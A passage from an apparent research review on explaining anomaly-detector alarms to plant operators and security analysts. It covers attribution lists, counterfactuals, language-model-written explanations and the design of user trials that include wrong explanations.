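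The best list length also depends on how long each check takes, as one participant pointed out. If every check takes ten minutes, a two-feature list that omits the responsible feature wastes 20 minutes, and a ten-feature list that omits it wastes 100. If the shorter list omits it for 20% of alarms and the longer list for 5%, the average waste per alarm is 4 minutes and 5 minutes, respectively. The shorter list therefore wastes slightly less time on average but omits the responsible feature four times as often.

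With seven participants, the difference between average ratings of 4.14 and 4.29 could come from one person giving a rating one point higher. Most of the seven were security specialists or engineers, and only one had "operator" in their job title.

Fung and colleagues conclude that their best attribution method would be moderately useful. Its accuracy on SWaT roughly matched the medium error rates, but at those rates only the 20-feature list reached "moderately useful". Ranking by raw error roughly matched the high error rates, at which no list scored above 2.14. The people who gave these ratings were predicting usefulness and had not used the lists to find a fault.

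### Decisions with and without an explanation

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested something close to a list of top features in a small experiment. Participants classified network intrusion alerts, either alone or with an AI assistant that guided them to the relevant features. They were right 65.4% of the time alone and 86.5% with one round of guidance, and focusing on the relevant features also made them faster.

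The percentages are consistent with 13 participants each judging four alerts per condition, one of which was a false alarm. None of the 13 recognised the false alarm without guidance, while seven did with it and six still accepted it. Those seven account for most of the eleven extra correct answers. This is encouraging because analysts complain most about false alarms, but generalising from so few alerts would be risky.

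Accuracy fell back to 65.4% with an iterative version of the assistant. Participants saw it as two tools, one showing every feature and one showing only the relevant ones, and some became unsure which to follow. Everyone seems to have received the same alerts in this condition, so those alerts may also have been harder. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more explanation is always better.

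*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in general, found mixed results for counterfactuals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. For the stuck sensor, the point counterfactual is a reading of 4.67 on sensor 1, and the interval counterfactual is any reading from 4.67 to 11.33.

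Only the intervals significantly improved participants' understanding of the model and their demonstrated trust, compared with no explanation. The experiment did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found from point counterfactuals. Intervals may also suit operators because someone who sees only 4.67 could mistake it for the correct reading, whereas the interval is centred on the true value of 8.

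In a study from *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), explanations based on unusual feature values helped people understand why a forecast had gone badly wrong, but did not change their trust in the model or their support for deploying it. This may be a good outcome for operators, since understanding a model's mistakes is no reason to trust it more.

Higher trust helps only when the advice is right. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. An analyst could similarly trust a false alarm because it comes with a tidy list of suspicious features.

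To detect misplaced trust, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, because people who copy a mostly correct AI also score well on average accuracy. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens with help from an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant matched.

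Much less evidence exists on whether explanations help with security alarms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that little research has tested whether signals such as a confidence score affect whether analysts escalate an alert. Such research is scarcest where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, as is usual in security.

Research on counterfactuals for sensor readings over time has also focused mostly on algorithms, and user studies are still needed, according to *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of methods for time-series classifiers. The survey warns that people may ignore a counterfactual that is too complex or unrealistic, or lose trust in the system because of it.

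Operators would probably find the format natural. *PUPAE* (2024) examined the checklists and manuals of frontline practitioners in several fields and found that most describe an anomaly as normal data with a particular corruption. An engineer might say that the machine is running normally at load 10, except that sensor 1 has frozen at 3. Such a description would also help operators decide whom to send. *PUPAE* gives the example of an oil refinery, which may need a hydraulic engineer or only an intern with a new sensor battery. However, this doesn't show that operators make fewer mistakes when explanations use a familiar format.

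### Explanations written by language models

A list of sensor codes and numbers takes some expertise to read, so researchers have tried turning it into sentences. *TSXplain* (2019) did this for time series, using statistical features and a neural network's output. Experts rated its explanations of 20 series from a machine anomaly dataset, and most were satisfied with the reasoning. The ratings measure whether the text seemed sensible to the experts, who did not have to use it to diagnose a machine.

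Large language models can add background knowledge as well as grammar. Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, a master's thesis, built such a system for the SWaT water plant in three stages:

1. Assemble a knowledge base from the plant's technical documents and MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against industrial systems.
2. Run the detector and compute attributions, using a combination of methods from earlier research.
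3. Search the knowledge base for passages relevant to the anomaly, and have a language model write an explanation from those passages and the attributions.

The search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to stop the language model from making up details, such as a component or a connection between two components. Dutta also notes that language models often get numbers wrong, which matters when the input is a table of sensor readings.

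AXIS scored 42% higher than a simpler baseline on overall quality and 150% higher on the accuracy of its statements about attackers' methods. Users said they felt more confident, found the explanations easier to act on and needed less mental effort. However, the users were Dutta's acquaintances, and their confidence helps only if the explanations are right.

Retrieval cannot correct a wrong attribution by itself. Suppose sensor 2 of the example machine measures outlet pressure, and the language model receives the ranking by raw error, which puts sensor 2 first. It might write, "Outlet pressure is 4.8, well above the expected 2.88. The manual lists a blocked outlet as a common cause. Inspect the outlet." The numbers are correct and the advice is in the manual, but the outlet is fine and sensor 1 is broken.

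The written version is more dangerous than the list it came from because it presents a narrow lead as a diagnosis. In the list, sensor 2 has an error of 3.69 and sensor 1 has 3.24, so an engineer can see that they are close and may check both. The manual passage makes the diagnosis look better supported, but the system retrieved it only because sensor 2 came first.

A language model that wrote its accounts from the top five features would start without the manipulated component in about 30% of attacks. This estimate uses the medium error rates in the survey, which approximate those of the best combined attributions on SWaT.

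Giving a language model a catalogue of attack methods can also bias its explanations. An attack is a sensible guess in SWaT's data, but in most plants a frozen reading is more likely to come from a broken sensor, and the model may well describe it as a forged signal.

Background knowledge could sometimes correct a bad ranking. If the manual gives the normal proportions and the control log shows a load of 10, a language model might identify sensor 1 as the abnormal one. This would help the operator, but the text would then be a separate diagnosis rather than an explanation of the detector. The text should therefore show which sentences come from the attribution, which from documents and which from the language model's own inference, and the original scores should appear beside it.

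Fluent explanations have not always led to better decisions in other settings. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study in which researchers concluded that language-model explanations "do not necessarily improve decision-making". The explanations could increase trust without increasing accuracy.

### Trials that include wrong explanations

Whether explanations help overall depends on how often they are right and how strongly operators follow the wrong ones. In an invented example, operators find the cause of 60% of alarms without an explanation, 80% with a correct one and 30% with a wrong one. If 70% of explanations are correct, operators find the cause of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65% of alarms. If only half are correct, they find 55%, which is worse than having no explanations. Researchers can't work out the real balance from a study that shows operators only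 correct explanations.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial that is a useful model for testing whether explanations help operators. 167 security analysts sorted a queue of 25 emails into malicious and harmless ones. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 59 saw them in an order chosen with the help of an AI agent, but did not know about the agent. The remaining 56 saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent was sometimes wrong, as agents are in practice.

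Comparing the last two groups separates the benefit of a better order from the combined benefit of verdicts and explanations, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of explanations. A trial of alarm explanations would need another group that sees the alarm and its score but no reasons, and should also include a group that sees features ranked by raw error.

Alarms in a trial should arrive at a realistic rate over whole shifts, because four alerts are too few to tire an operator. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, one analyst reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200. A trial in which half the alarms are real would miss the effect of long runs of false alarms, when an explanation might save the most time or go unread. The trial should also include benign triggers in proportion to how often they occur.

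The alarms should come from staged faults and attacks or from well-documented incidents, as in tests of cause localisation. The explanations should be the method's actual output, including its mistakes. If the trial also tests accounts written by a language model, the model should receive the same attributions, including the mistaken ones.

The main results would be how often people named the right cause, how long they took, and how many real attacks they dismissed. Researchers should report these separately for correct and wrong explanations. They could also log each time an analyst revises a judgement after reading an explanation, as the software in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) did. They should count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, because a method that produces many of both may change many judgements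 without improving them overall.

Finding participants will probably be the hardest part. Mink and colleagues needed nearly a year to recruit 18 practitioners. Asiri and colleagues invited ten experts to interviews or focus groups, and all declined, citing company privacy rules, data protection law or the risk of revealing weaknesses.

The pilot projects that Fung and colleagues recommend could avoid this problem, because the participants would be doing their normal jobs and the data could stay in the plant. The plant could switch explanations on for randomly chosen shifts and compare how long operators take to find the confirmed cause with and without them. Showing operators deliberately wrong explanations would be unsafe in a running process, so that part of the trial belongs in a training simulator, with the same operators and alarm screen.
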